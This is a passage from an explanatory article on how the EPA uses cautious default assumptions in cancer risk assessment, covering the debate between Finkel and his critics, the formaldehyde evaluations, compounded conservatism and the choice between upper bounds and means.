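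The committee asked EPA for clearer criteria but couldn't agree on any of its own. Some members thought the choice belonged to people who answer to voters. Others replied that refusing to recommend anything was also a policy choice. The report included two opposing appendices, one by Finkel and one by Roger McClellan and Warner North.

### Finkel's case for plausible conservatism

Under Finkel's proposal, which he called "plausible conservatism", EPA would ask experts which of the rival models for filling a gap in knowledge are plausible and adopt the most protective of those as the default. It would then describe the uncertainty in the model's inputs, check the results against human data where possible, and tell readers that the estimates lean toward safety.

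Plausibility limits how protective a default can be. For example, some researchers had proposed a model in which small doses of a carcinogen are disproportionately dangerous. It was more protective than the straight-line model, but Finkel would not have made it a default because experts didn't find it plausible as a general rule.

Finkel's standard for leaving a default was "persuasive evidence, as reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists", that the alternative had become the most protective of the plausible models. A less protective model can meet this standard only if experts no longer find the default plausible, while a more protective one needs only a consensus that it is plausible itself. Finkel acknowledged this asymmetry and thought the need for a consensus would keep such cases rare.

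He compared a regulator to a traveler who doesn't know whether the line at the airport will take no time or 20 minutes. She allows for more than the average wait, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting at the gate. Congress seemed to share this attitude, since the Clean Air Act requires "an ample margin of safety" for some pollutants.

Finkel's strongest argument is that scientists had put far more effort into showing that chemicals are safer than the defaults imply than into showing that they are more dangerous, for instance by studying whether several chemicals are worse in combination. If so, researchers are more likely to find and correct an agency's mistakes when its initial risk estimates are too high than when they are too low. Requiring a consensus would also stop EPA from changing its estimates whenever one scientist objected strongly enough.

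### McClellan and North's objection

In the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, McClellan and North objected to using protectiveness as a test of whether new science could replace a default, though they didn't object to protective defaults themselves. Suppose a company spends ten years finding out how a chemical causes tumors in rats, and most experts now think the risk is much lower than the default implies. Under Finkel's standard, the old estimate stays in place as long as it remains plausible. McClellan and North feared that this would discourage research and keep estimates at the level the defaults set.

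McClellan and North also worried that when decision-makers receive a single number, whoever chose the assumptions behind it has largely made the decision for them. They wanted scientists to report the whole range of plausible results and how likely each was, and officials to decide how cautious to be and take responsibility for that choice. In their example, a traveler going to the airport would rather hear that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20 percent chance of a 10- to 30-minute delay, than get one padded figure.

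Finkel described this approach as leaving decision-makers to add a safety margin to a mid-range estimate. He argued that they can't choose a sensible margin until someone has worked out what the more alarming models predict. McClellan and North could accept that, since they wanted officials to see those models as well.

Finkel's main disagreement with McClellan and North is about what to do while two models are both plausible. If one gives a risk of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000, Finkel would keep the first as EPA's estimate, and McClellan and North would report both. Reporting both is a more honest account of what scientists know. But an agency with dozens of pollutants to regulate also needs a rule for when to stop using the default, and McClellan and North offered none. They agreed that EPA needed better criteria but relied on scientific judgment and outside review, which EPA already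 used.

Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001) made a broader case against the defaults in *The Time Has Come for Reconsidering the Role of Generic Default Assumptions*, tracing their use to unusual conditions in the early 1970s. Barnard and Morgan were lawyers, but McClellan had been president of the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, so he knew firsthand the kind of research that Finkel's standard might discourage.

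### Early departures from the defaults

EPA's record by 1994 offers some evidence on both fears. Several chemicals, including unleaded gasoline, cause kidney tumors in male rats. Researchers traced the tumors to a protein that male rats make in large amounts and that nobody had detected in people. In 1991, with the support of its outside Science Advisory Board, EPA decided to ignore tumors that arose only this way. So new science could replace a default, although at least one researcher still suspected that other proteins might play the same role in people.

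EPA also cut its cancer risk estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent, almost ninefold after studies of how animals and people break it down. Outside reviewers approved the new model, but later papers pointed out that it did not account for uncertainty in its inputs, and one analysis suggested that EPA should have raised the estimate if it wanted to stay protective. The old model used cautious inputs and the new one used mid-range inputs, so the drop came partly from less caution and not only from better science. Readers could not have known this from the two estimates alone.

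The board was stricter about trichloroethylene, a solvent used to degrease metal. One theory of how the solvent causes liver tumors in mice implied that people were much less sensitive, which would have supported a lower risk estimate. In 1987 the board called the theory "plausible but unproven" and declined to endorse departing from the default assumption. It also encouraged more research, which suggests that a demanding standard doesn't have to stop research.

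### Data first, defaults second

In 2004, EPA staff responded to complaints that the agency's estimates were too high, too low or too hard to follow. They wrote that assessors now examined all the relevant data first and used a default only if the data were inadequate. Previously, assessors had started with the default and asked whether the data justified departing from it. EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines adopted the new approach.

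The change moves the burden of proof from the company, which had to show that the default was wrong for its chemical, to EPA, which now has to explain why the company's data aren't good enough. It doesn't settle how good the data must be, so the argument of 1994 could continue as a dispute over data quality. The staff also kept a protective aim. EPA's policy was that assessments should neither knowingly underestimate risks nor "grossly overestimate" them, which leaves room for smaller overestimates.

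In 2009, *Science and Decisions*, a report by a third National Research Council committee, recommended that EPA depart from a default only when an alternative was "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. This standard is easier to meet than Finkel's, because an alternative can meet it even if the default remains plausible. The report also proposed extending the straight-line assumption to many harms other than cancer, unless evidence pointed to a safe threshold. Several toxicologists objected that straight-line effects at low doses are the exception for such harms. EPA's main response, a framework published in 2014, adopted the committee's advice to plan each assessment around the decision it must inform.

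### Formaldehyde

Formaldehyde has been a test case for these standards for decades. Manufacturers use it in wood glues, plastics and many other products, and people's bodies make small amounts. In an early experiment, rats that breathed 14.3 parts per million (ppm) developed many nasal cancers. Straight-line extrapolation from that result predicted 37 tumors at 5.6 ppm and 15 at 2 ppm, but the researchers found two at 5.6 ppm and none at 2 ppm.

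Part of the explanation was how much formaldehyde reached the animals' tissues. It binds proteins to DNA in the nose, and researchers can measure these cross-links. They rose steeply with concentration in rats, and monkeys, which breathe more like people, had far fewer of them at the same concentration. McClellan and North used EPA's successive estimates to show what research could do:

| Measure of exposure | Upper bound on lifetime cancer risk at 1 ppm |
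|---|---|
| Concentration in the air (default) | 1 in 63 |
| Cross-links in rats | 1 in 360 |
| Cross-links in monkeys | 1 in 3,000 |

The upper bound fell almost fiftyfold, while the lower bound stayed at zero. But EPA used the cross-links only to measure the dose and did not claim that they caused the cancers. It was still unclear whether small doses carry a small risk or none.

EPA's offices and advisers later disagreed about how to estimate formaldehyde's cancer risk. In August 2024 the agency's central toxicology program finished an assessment with a cancer estimate that treated risk as proportional to exposure. The chemicals office, which was deciding whether formaldehyde posed an "unreasonable risk" under the Toxic Substances Control Act, asked outside scientists whether it should use that figure. They largely advised against it. Many of them thought the cancers came mainly from a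 process other than direct damage to DNA, so exposures too low to trigger that process would be safe. The office used the figure anyway in its December 2024 evaluation. In a notice a year later, it attributed that decision to the agency's leadership in 2024.

In December 2025, under new leadership, EPA proposed the opposite. Its *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) treats irritation of the eyes and airways as the first harm to prevent. EPA still says that high, sustained exposure can cause cancer, but it argues that preventing irritation will also prevent cancer, so it gives no separate numerical estimate of the cancer risk.

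CIRS's *U.S. EPA Releases Draft Update on Formaldehyde Risk Calculation, Seeks Public Comments* reports that the draft starts from 0.3 ppm and applies a safety factor of 1. The usual factor of 10 for differences between people would have given 0.03 ppm. One group of advisers had said no factor was necessary, and another had suggested 1 or 3. Part of the reasoning is that irritation happens where the gas touches the body, so differences in how quickly people absorb or break down the chemical hardly matter.

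The older estimates depend heavily on the choice of model. For someone who breathed 0.3 ppm for a lifetime, a straight-line model gives an upper bound on cancer risk of about 1 in 200 with the original default and about 1 in 10,000 with the monkey data. If the threshold theory is right and 0.3 ppm is below the threshold, the risk is zero.

Finkel's standard would probably have ruled out the new approach. EPA's toxicology program had reached a different conclusion only 16 months earlier, and the advisers attributed the new view to "many Committee members", which falls short of a general consensus. Supporters of the draft can answer that those members saw "overwhelming" evidence for their view, and that controlled studies of people are better than extrapolation from rats. If the straight line is no longer plausible for formaldehyde, even Finkel would drop it. But the draft also fits poorly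 with McClellan and North's request that scientists report both estimates while both models were plausible, because it would give officials no cancer estimate.

EPA handled another protective assumption in the same evaluation differently. To estimate the risk from factory emissions, it assumed that people living 100 to 1,000 meters away breathe the same high concentrations for all 78 years of their lives. EPA's web page *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* calls such assumptions "extremely conservative". They were one of several reasons EPA decided that outdoor air did not contribute significantly to the unreasonable risk. The agency left the default in the calculation and allowed for it in the decision, where readers can see and dispute the adjustment.

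The December 2025 draft keeps the finding that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers. The public comment period closed on February 2, 2026, and EPA was still considering the draft that spring, according to the National Law Review. Meanwhile, the agency continued work on a rule to reduce the risk and convened a panel on the rule's effects on small businesses, according to the American Chemistry Council's *EPA's TSCA Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*. In September 2026, EPA's page still listed the draft as the latest step.

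## What happens when cautious assumptions are multiplied

The EPA estimates cancer risk by multiplying several numbers, such as how much of a chemical a factory emits, how much of it people take in, and how likely each unit is to cause cancer. If assessors choose a cautious value for every number, the caution multiplies too, which is known as compounding.

In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) give an example in which a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor sets each factor at twice its mean. Because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, the estimate is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times the mean risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that doublings that may each look prudent could easily produce an implausible estimate.

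Their account of benzene, a carcinogen found in gasoline and industrial emissions, includes figures for a real example. EPA's early estimate of benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant was about five times its final estimate. The agency modeled the gas's spread using weather data from Pittsburgh, where the air often keeps pollution near the ground. Industry critics reran the model with local weather and concluded that EPA's figures were more than 50 percent too high on average. Two of the agency's own analysts thought its estimate of benzene's potency was four times too high. Multiplying these factors gives 5 × 1.5 × 4 = 30. But EPA corrected the emissions estimate itself, which leaves a factor of six if the industry critics and the two analysts were right.

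Nichols and Zeckhauser also cited an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. The analysts considered only two options for each of three choices: whether to use results from rats or mice, whether to convert doses by body weight or surface area, and whether risk falls in proportion to dose or faster. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Under its usual procedure, EPA would have chosen the most cautious option each time and arrived at the highest estimate.

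How far the highest estimate is above the mean depends on how likely the cautious options are to be right, as well as on the 35,000-fold range. Suppose, to simplify, that the choices are independent and that each one changes the estimate about 33-fold. The highest estimate is then only about seven times the mean if each cautious option has a 50 percent chance of being right, but almost 500 times the mean if each has a 10 percent chance.

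### Multiplying 95th percentiles

Most factors in a risk estimate can take a continuous range of values, and analysts often assume that these values are lognormally distributed. The logarithm of the quantity then follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it.

Suppose a risk is the product of *n* independent lognormal factors, and the natural logarithm of each has a standard deviation of σ. If an assessor sets every factor at its 95th percentile, each logarithm is 1.645σ above its median. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the logarithm of the estimated risk is 1.645*n*σ above its median. But the standard deviation of the risk's logarithm is only σ√*n*, because high values of some factors partly offset low values of others. The estimate is therefore 1.645√*n* standard deviations above the median, which puts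 it at percentile Φ(1.645√*n*), where Φ converts standard deviations on a bell curve into percentiles.

| Factors set at the 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the true risk is higher | Chance according to a common shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99.0th | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

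The shortcut in the last column multiplies the 5 percent chances together. Finkel (1989), in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, a reply to the critics, called this close to "sleight-of-hand" because it counts only the cases in which every factor is higher than the assessor assumed. The true risk can also exceed the estimate when one factor is far higher than assumed and four others are a little lower. However, Finkel overstated the error by comparing the correct result for three factors with the shortcut's result for five. Compounding is much weaker than the shortcut implies, but a 1 in 8,500 chance of being too low is still far more cautious than the 1 in 20 the assessor chose for each factor.

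Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, derived the same kind of result analytically and noted that the amount of compounding depends on the number of inputs, the percentile chosen and how uncertain the inputs are relative to one another. The table assumes that they are equally uncertain, which gives the most compounding. If one factor is uncertain by a factor of 10 and two others by a factor of only 1.4, setting all three at their 95th percentiles puts the product at about the 98th percentile, compared with the 99.8th if all three were equally uncertain. This is because the most uncertain factor accounts for almost all the uncertainty in the product.

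Assessors also don't set every factor high. If they set two of five equally uncertain factors at the 95th percentile and the rest at their medians, the product is at the 93rd percentile. If they set three high, it is at the 98.6th percentile. So readers can't tell how cautious an estimate is just from finding several cautious assumptions in it.

The formula also holds only if the errors are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, none of them cancel, and the product stays at the 95th percentile however many factors there are. If the logarithms of five factors have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the product is at about the 98th percentile, and the chance that the true risk is higher is about 1 in 60, compared with 1 in 8,500 under independence.

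In Finkel's example, such a correlation might arise when an assessor overlooks an indirect route of exposure and so underestimates both the average concentration that people are exposed to and the number of people exposed. Correlated errors like these also raise the mean risk, because the worst values tend to occur together. Anyone who applies the formula, whether to solvents or to a chain of steps leading to harm from AI, therefore needs a reason to think the errors are independent.

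### Finkel's reply about the mean

A percentile shows how likely an estimate is to be too low, but not how it compares with the mean. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the mean, so Finkel's strongest reply was that a cautious estimate could be close to the mean or even below it.

The spread factor measures the uncertainty in a lognormal quantity. Multiplying and dividing the median by it gives a range with a 68 percent chance of containing the true value. The risk described earlier whose mean was 14 times its median had a spread factor of 10. Finkel pointed out in a footnote to his National Academies appendix that if each factor is so uncertain that its 95th percentile is below its mean, adding more steps makes the estimate less cautious relative to the mean.

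The 95th percentile of a factor is e^(1.645σ) times its median, and the mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median. The mean grows faster as σ increases, because σ is squared. The two are equal when σ is 3.29, which is a spread factor of about 27. For five independent factors, the ratio of the cautious estimate to the mean is the ratio for one factor raised to the fifth power:

| Spread factor of each factor | 95th percentile ÷ mean, one factor | Five 95th percentiles multiplied ÷ mean risk |
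|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 90 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 860 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 290 |
| 27 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The overestimate grows until the spread factor is about 5 and then shrinks. At a spread factor of 10, which many people would call very uncertain, multiplying five cautious assumptions still gives an estimate 290 times the mean. Finkel's reply therefore refutes the critics only if the uncertainty in each factor is enormous.

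Finkel's reply also has a problem when many factors are that uncertain. If five factors each have a spread factor of 30, the mean of their product is about 3.6 trillion times the median. A median cancer risk of one in a billion would then imply a mean risk of 3,600, but a risk is a probability and can't exceed 1. The lognormal curve must stop describing the risk long before that point, so the reply can apply to one or two extremely uncertain factors but hardly to five.

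His argument is more persuasive as a warning about how to correct for compounding. His 1989 article considered three factors, each with a spread factor of 10. Multiplying their 95th percentiles gives about 30 times the mean risk. The 95th percentile of the final risk is only about a quarter of the mean, though a critic might propose using it because it has the 5 percent chance of being too low that the assessor originally intended. Multiplying three 90th percentiles gives about two and a half times the mean, which would be moderately cautious for a regulator who cares about the size of errors as well as their frequency.

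### How uncertain the factors are

To know which rows of the table apply, we need to know how widely real quantities vary. Several published figures allow rough estimates. Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, reported averages and high-end values for how much water people drink and how long they are exposed to contamination. Finkel estimated how much people differ in their susceptibility to carcinogens, and in Finkel's shorter version of his article he also described a survey of radon in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes. The appendix cites a 1977 calculation of the uncertainty that results from testing chemicals on small groups of animals. Fitting a lognormal curve to each gives these spread factors:

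| Quantity | Published figures | Approximate spread factor |
|---|---|---|
| Water drunk per day | Mean 1.4 liters, 90th percentile about 2 | 1.4 |
| Years of exposure | Mean 9, 95th percentile about 30 | 3 |
| Radon in Pennsylvania homes | Mean higher than the level in about 80% of homes | 5 |
| Human susceptibility to carcinogens | 5% of people about 25 times more susceptible than average | 7 |
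| Cancer potency from an animal test | 90% range can span a factor of 100,000 | 33 |

Only the last spread factor is above 27. The first four describe variability between people or houses, while the last describes uncertainty about a single chemical. Exposure estimates consist mostly of quantities like the first two, and the critics are right that multiplying cautious values for these quantities produces large overestimates.

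A complete risk estimate multiplies exposure by potency. Suppose an assessor assumes that someone drinks 2 liters of contaminated water a day for 30 years, rather than the average 1.4 liters for 9 years, which makes the estimated exposure nearly five times the mean. The assessor also uses the 95th percentile of the chemical's potency. If the potency has a spread factor of 33, that percentile is about 0.7 times the mean potency, and the final estimate is only about three times the mean risk. If the spread factor is 3, the final estimate is 16 times the mean risk.

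A spread factor of 33 probably overstates, in most cases, how far potency could exceed the best estimate. A lognormal quantity with that spread factor has a 95th percentile about 300 times its median. But Nichols and Zeckhauser reported that EPA's use of an upper confidence limit usually raised its potency estimate only two- or threefold above the best-fitting value, although in some cases by several orders of magnitude. Where the upper limit is that close, most of the 100,000-fold range must lie below the best estimate. A long tail of lower risks doesn't raise the mean, so Finkel's reply doesn't work in those cases.

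This comparison covers only chance variation among the test animals. Using mice to predict human risk and assuming a straight line may add much more uncertainty, in both directions.

### Factors that assessors leave out

When assessors leave a factor out of the compounding formula, they in effect multiply by 1, and Finkel argued that this often makes estimates too low. For example, assessors in the 1980s generally treated people as equally susceptible to carcinogens. They also tended to consider only direct exposure, such as drinking contaminated water, even though people may take in more of some chemicals by breathing the vapor in a hot shower.

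Some assumptions that critics called cautious sometimes understated risk. Vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic, causes liver cancer in people. When researchers at Harvard estimated its potency by drawing a straight line from the high-dose groups in an animal experiment, they got a figure nine times lower than the one from the low-dose groups. The body converts vinyl chloride into a more harmful substance with an enzyme that can't keep up at high doses, so the effect levels off as the dose rises. When an effect levels off like this, a straight line from high doses to zero makes low doses look safer than they are.

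Better data can also reveal errors that roughly cancel. EPA once reduced its estimate of arsenic emissions from the main stacks of a copper smelter in Tacoma, Washington, about fourfold. It also found it had underestimated leaks from valves and other equipment by about a factor of two. The leaks were near the ground, where people were more likely to breathe in the arsenic, so the two corrections nearly balanced.

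These examples weaken the claim that EPA's estimates must be far too high because they contain many cautious assumptions. But they don't show that the omissions usually cancel the caution. Finkel's list also has the same weakness as the critics', since each side chose examples that supported its view.

### Simulations of risk at waste sites

Analysts can check for compounding with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then see where the official estimate falls in the distribution of results. The EPA issued guidelines for such methods in 1997.

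*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two ways of describing the result, by the percentile at which the estimate falls and by the ratio of the estimate to the true value at the intended percentile. The two can give very different impressions. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of three independent, equally uncertain inputs always puts the product at the 99.8th percentile. But the estimate is only twice the true 95th percentile of the risk if each input has a spread factor of 1.4, and about 120 times as high if each has a spread factor of 10.

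Cullen also examined five simulations from earlier studies and found dramatic compounding in some and much less in others. Dividing every EPA estimate by the same number to correct for compounding would therefore leave some estimates too high and make others too low.

Much of the other evidence comes from Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA based its estimates there on a "reasonable maximum exposure". Under its guidance, a typical assessment of contaminated groundwater assumed that an adult drank 2 liters of it a day, almost every day, for 30 years. The assessor set the chemical's concentration at an upper confidence limit on the average or the highest level detected, whichever was lower.

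Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, argued that this guidance undermined EPA's own policy. By their account, the agency had decided that no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people exposed should face a risk above its cleanup goal, but then specified inputs that, when multiplied, protected far more people than that policy required. This objection applies however much caution is desirable, because officials can't really choose a level of protection if multiplying the inputs produces a different one.

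Viscusi and Hamilton took the highest risk from swallowing contaminated soil or water at each of 67 sites and recalculated it, replacing EPA's cautious values for intake, years of exposure and concentration with means. The average risk across the sites fell twentyfold, from 3.8 percent to 0.19 percent. Under EPA's rules, a lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000 normally called for cleanup, site managers decided what to do about risks between that and 1 in a million, and lower risks generally required no action.

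| EPA's usual response to the risk | Sites, using EPA's inputs | Sites, using mean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up | 94% | 54% |
| Site manager decides | 5% | 43% |
| No cleanup | 1% | 3% |

*Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) found in a larger analysis of 141 sites that EPA's inputs gave risks 27 times as high as mean inputs did. With mean inputs, cleanup would have become discretionary at over 40 percent of the sites that required it. But even with mean inputs, more than half of the 67 sites in the smaller analysis were above the level that normally called for cleanup, so compounding doesn't account for most of those decisions.

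The expected number of cancers changed less than the risk to the most exposed person. At 99 sites with suitable data, replacing EPA's assumptions reduced the expected cases over 30 years from 699 to 204. Part of that reduction came from assuming that cancers take ten years to develop and giving future cases less weight than present ones.

Viscusi and Hamilton also ran simulations for 86 sites, and EPA's estimate fell in the 99th percentile of the simulated risks at nearly two thirds of them. When EPA's mid-Atlantic office simulated one example 5,000 times, the official estimate fell between the 95th and 99th percentiles. The office considered this "appropriately protective as intended", although it is still more protective than the goal that Burmaster and Harris described. The critics have the better case, because a single example is much weaker evidence than simulations of 86 sites.

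None of this shows how many cancers the sites caused. EPA's mid-Atlantic office entered each chemical's potency as a fixed number, so its simulation tested only the assumptions about exposure. This was common practice; Poulter observed in *Monte Carlo Simulations* that analysts had used the method mainly for exposure, although they could also apply it to potency. The calculations with mean inputs also changed only the assumptions about how much of each chemical people took in. If EPA's potency figures were too low, the estimates with mean exposures could have been too low.

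Exposure varies between people, so an estimate at the 99th percentile may be accurate for one resident in a hundred. Whether it is too cautious depends on whether the government intends to protect that resident.

At some sites the exposed people were hypothetical, because EPA's assessors assumed that people would live on a waste site if houses could be built there. This amounts to setting the probability of development at 100 percent. If the real probability were 10 percent, that alone would raise the expected risk tenfold. Of 145 sites in Viscusi and Hamilton's study, 126 had risks of at least 1 in 10,000, but only 86 did without the hypothetical residents. EPA changed its approach to future land use in 1995, according to *The Superfund Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology.

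### Comparisons with cancer in people

A more direct way to test whether EPA's potency estimates are too high is to compare predictions from animal data with cancers in people. Allen, Crump and Shipp published such a comparison in 1988. Finkel reported that researchers had reasonably reliable data on both animals and people for only about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke, vinyl chloride and chromium. On average, potencies extrapolated from animals by cautious methods agreed fairly well with those observed in people.

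If every cautious step in the animal calculation had inflated the result, the predictions should have been well above the human figures. They were not, which is evidence against the claim that EPA's potency estimates are routinely hundreds of times too high. Finkel added that the human figures may themselves be too low, because they generally come from small groups of relatively healthy workers.

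However, estimates that agree fairly well on average can still be far off for individual chemicals. The comparison also favors substances that cause enough cancer in people for researchers to measure. An animal-based estimate would be most exaggerated for a chemical that causes cancer in mice but not in people, and such a chemical has no human potency to compare.

Goodman and Wilson addressed part of this gap in 1991 by looking at chemicals that had not been shown to cause cancer in people. A study that finds no extra cancers can set an upper limit on a chemical's potency, because a stronger carcinogen would probably have caused a visible increase. A prediction from animal data is too high if it exceeds that limit. A prediction below the limit may be right, but it may also be much too high, since the true potency could be zero. Finkel's appendix lists both studies among the evidence that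 EPA's estimates were "not markedly conservative". The upper limits support that claim only weakly, because a small study sets a limit so high that almost any prediction would fall below it.

Both kinds of comparison also depend largely on workers who were exposed to much more of a chemical than the public is. The comparisons can therefore test whether scientists have converted doses from animals to people correctly, but not the straight line that EPA draws from high doses down to low ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser noted that this line often gives risks hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models do. At the doses most people encounter, the predicted lifetime risks are usually 1 in 10,000 or less, which is too small to detect reliably even in a very large population.

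## Whether decision-makers should be given the upper bound, the best estimate or the mean

Comparisons with cancer in people still leave a wide range of possible risks for most chemicals, but officials have to set limits. Assessors can give them an upper bound, a best estimate or a mean. The EPA traditionally gave the upper bound. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that officials should base most decisions about health on the mean.

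### The case for the mean

The argument for the mean starts from the idea that an estimate should use everything scientists know. Suppose one set of assumptions puts a chemical's cancer risk at 1 in 100,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and scientists give the lower figure a 90 percent chance of being right and the higher figure a 10 percent chance. An agency that reports only the upper bound or only the most likely figure ignores one of these possibilities. The mean weights each risk by its probability, giving 0.9 × 1 in 100,000 plus 0.1 × 1 in 10,000, or about 2 in 100,000. That is a fifth of the upper bound and almost twice the most likely figure.

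The next premise is that a person either gets cancer or doesn't, so only their total probability of getting it matters to them. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagined two chemicals. Chemical A carries a known risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. B's total risk is 5 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half of A's. But B's upper bound is ten times higher, so a regulator who compares upper bounds will choose A. Nichols and Zeckhauser called this the "chemical A mistake".

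Now suppose new evidence raises the chance that B is harmful from 5 to 15 percent. That makes B more dangerous than A, but of the three numbers only the mean changes:

| Annual cancer risk | Chemical A | Chemical B, 5% chance of harm | Chemical B, 15% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Highest plausible | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

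Some people defend upper bounds by arguing that most of us are risk-averse. Nichols and Zeckhauser replied that this misunderstands risk aversion. Someone might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. They pay the extra $100 because a fire is less bad with insurance than without it, and they don't have to pretend that a fire is likely. A and B have the same possible outcomes, so even a very risk-averse person should prefer B. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, a regulator can give each cancer death more weight without exaggerating how many there will be.

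The last premise is that money and attention are limited. If they weren't, overestimating a risk would do little harm, but an agency that devotes more of them to one danger has less for others.

### Misranking, and lead against benzene

If every estimate were too high by the same factor, officials could still tell which risks were largest, but uneven caution can reverse the order. Suppose one pesticide has a true risk of 2 in a million and another 1 in a million, and assessors overestimate the first twofold and the second tenfold. The estimates are then 4 and 10 in a million. An agency that bans the pesticide with the higher estimate will push farmers toward the more dangerous one.

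Ordinary procedures can produce this unevenness. Because EPA used results from the most sensitive animals, testing a chemical on more species tended to raise its estimated risk, even if the chemical was no more dangerous than others. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, warned that a substance may top a list of risks only because its estimate is the most biased. Belzer, a former White House budget office economist writing for a market-oriented research center, also disliked the phrase "cascading conservatism", a common name for compounding, and asked what the estimates were supposed to be conservative "with respect to".

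Finkel conceded in his National Academies appendix that caution can distort comparisons. He suggested keeping the level of caution roughly constant and producing separate mid-range estimates for ranking. But a constant level of caution still distorts comparisons, because it inflates the most uncertain risks most. Suppose two chemicals have the same mean risk and lognormal uncertainty, with spread factors of 1.4 and 5. Their 95th percentiles are 1.6 and 3.9 times the mean, so the less understood chemical looks more than twice as dangerous.

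Nichols and Zeckhauser's real example was the EPA's 1985 decision to tighten the limit on lead in gasoline. The EPA estimated that the rule would reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood by 150,000, and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. The benefits were at least three times the costs. Critics objected that gasoline with less lead would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

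EPA's risk estimates for benzene and lead were not directly comparable, because the benzene estimate was protective and the lead estimate was modest. For benzene, EPA extrapolated in a straight line from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million to the few parts per billion in ordinary air, then applied the result to the whole US population. For lead, it counted only effects that researchers had observed at or near current levels of exposure, and its estimate for adults covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data.

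Using a more cautious estimate for benzene than for lead didn't stop the rule. Even the cautious estimate attributed fewer than four cancers a year to benzene from service stations. Further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene emissions overall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded gasoline. So the case shows only that uneven caution could have led to a bad decision. It also doesn't show that the mean is better than every alternative, since equally cautious estimates for both substances would have made lead look even worse.

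Nichols and Zeckhauser believed that the government spent too much on preventing cancer compared with other hazards, partly because of inflated risk estimates. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, cite a median cost of $10.9 billion for each cancer case prevented at 99 Superfund sites, about a thousand times what economists think preventing a case is worth. That figure already uses EPA's cautious estimates of risk. Many of the cleanups would have failed a cost-benefit test even with these inflated benefits, yet they went ahead, so replacing upper bounds with means would not have been enough to stop them.

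### Crying wolf

Officials who know that assessors exaggerate may discount their estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser feared that such officials would rely more on what industry can afford and on short-term political pressure. They offered no evidence that this happened, but the worry is reasonable because officials generally knew the estimates were upper bounds without knowing how far above the mean they were.

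Suppose an official assumes that every estimate is ten times too high and divides both pesticides' estimates by 10. The safer pesticide's estimate falls from 10 in a million to 1, which is correct. The more dangerous one's falls from 4 in a million to 0.4, a fifth of its true risk, so the safer pesticide still appears riskier. An official can correct an exaggerated estimate only if the assessor explains how much caution went into it, as EPA partly did for formaldehyde from factories.

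### Finkel's replies and the traveler

Finkel agreed with Nichols and Zeckhauser that the best estimate is the wrong number to use. The best estimate of the risk from chemical B is zero, because that is the most likely value, so an official who received only that figure would overlook a one in twenty chance of serious harm. In criticizing best estimates, Finkel was therefore replying to people who wanted mid-range estimates, not to people who wanted the mean.

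He also argued that assessors can't find the mean without first exploring the upper end of the range. This is correct, since nobody could calculate B's mean without knowing that its risk might be 1 in 1,000. Assessors should therefore work out the upper bound, but that doesn't mean officials must base their decisions on it.

Finkel makes a similar objection to adding a safety margin later. Suppose two chemicals each have a best-estimate risk of 1 in a million, but the first chemical's risk could be as high as 3 in a million and the second's as high as 500 in a million. If an official multiplies both estimates by 10, the result is more than three times the first chemical's upper bound but only a fiftieth of the second's. A fixed margin added to a best estimate therefore gives an unknown amount of protection.

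The mean depends on probabilities that may be little more than guesses. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that nobody could objectively measure the probability that mice predict human risk correctly, or that risk falls in a straight line with dose. They proposed asking several experts for their subjective probabilities, and called full use of the mean a long-range goal.

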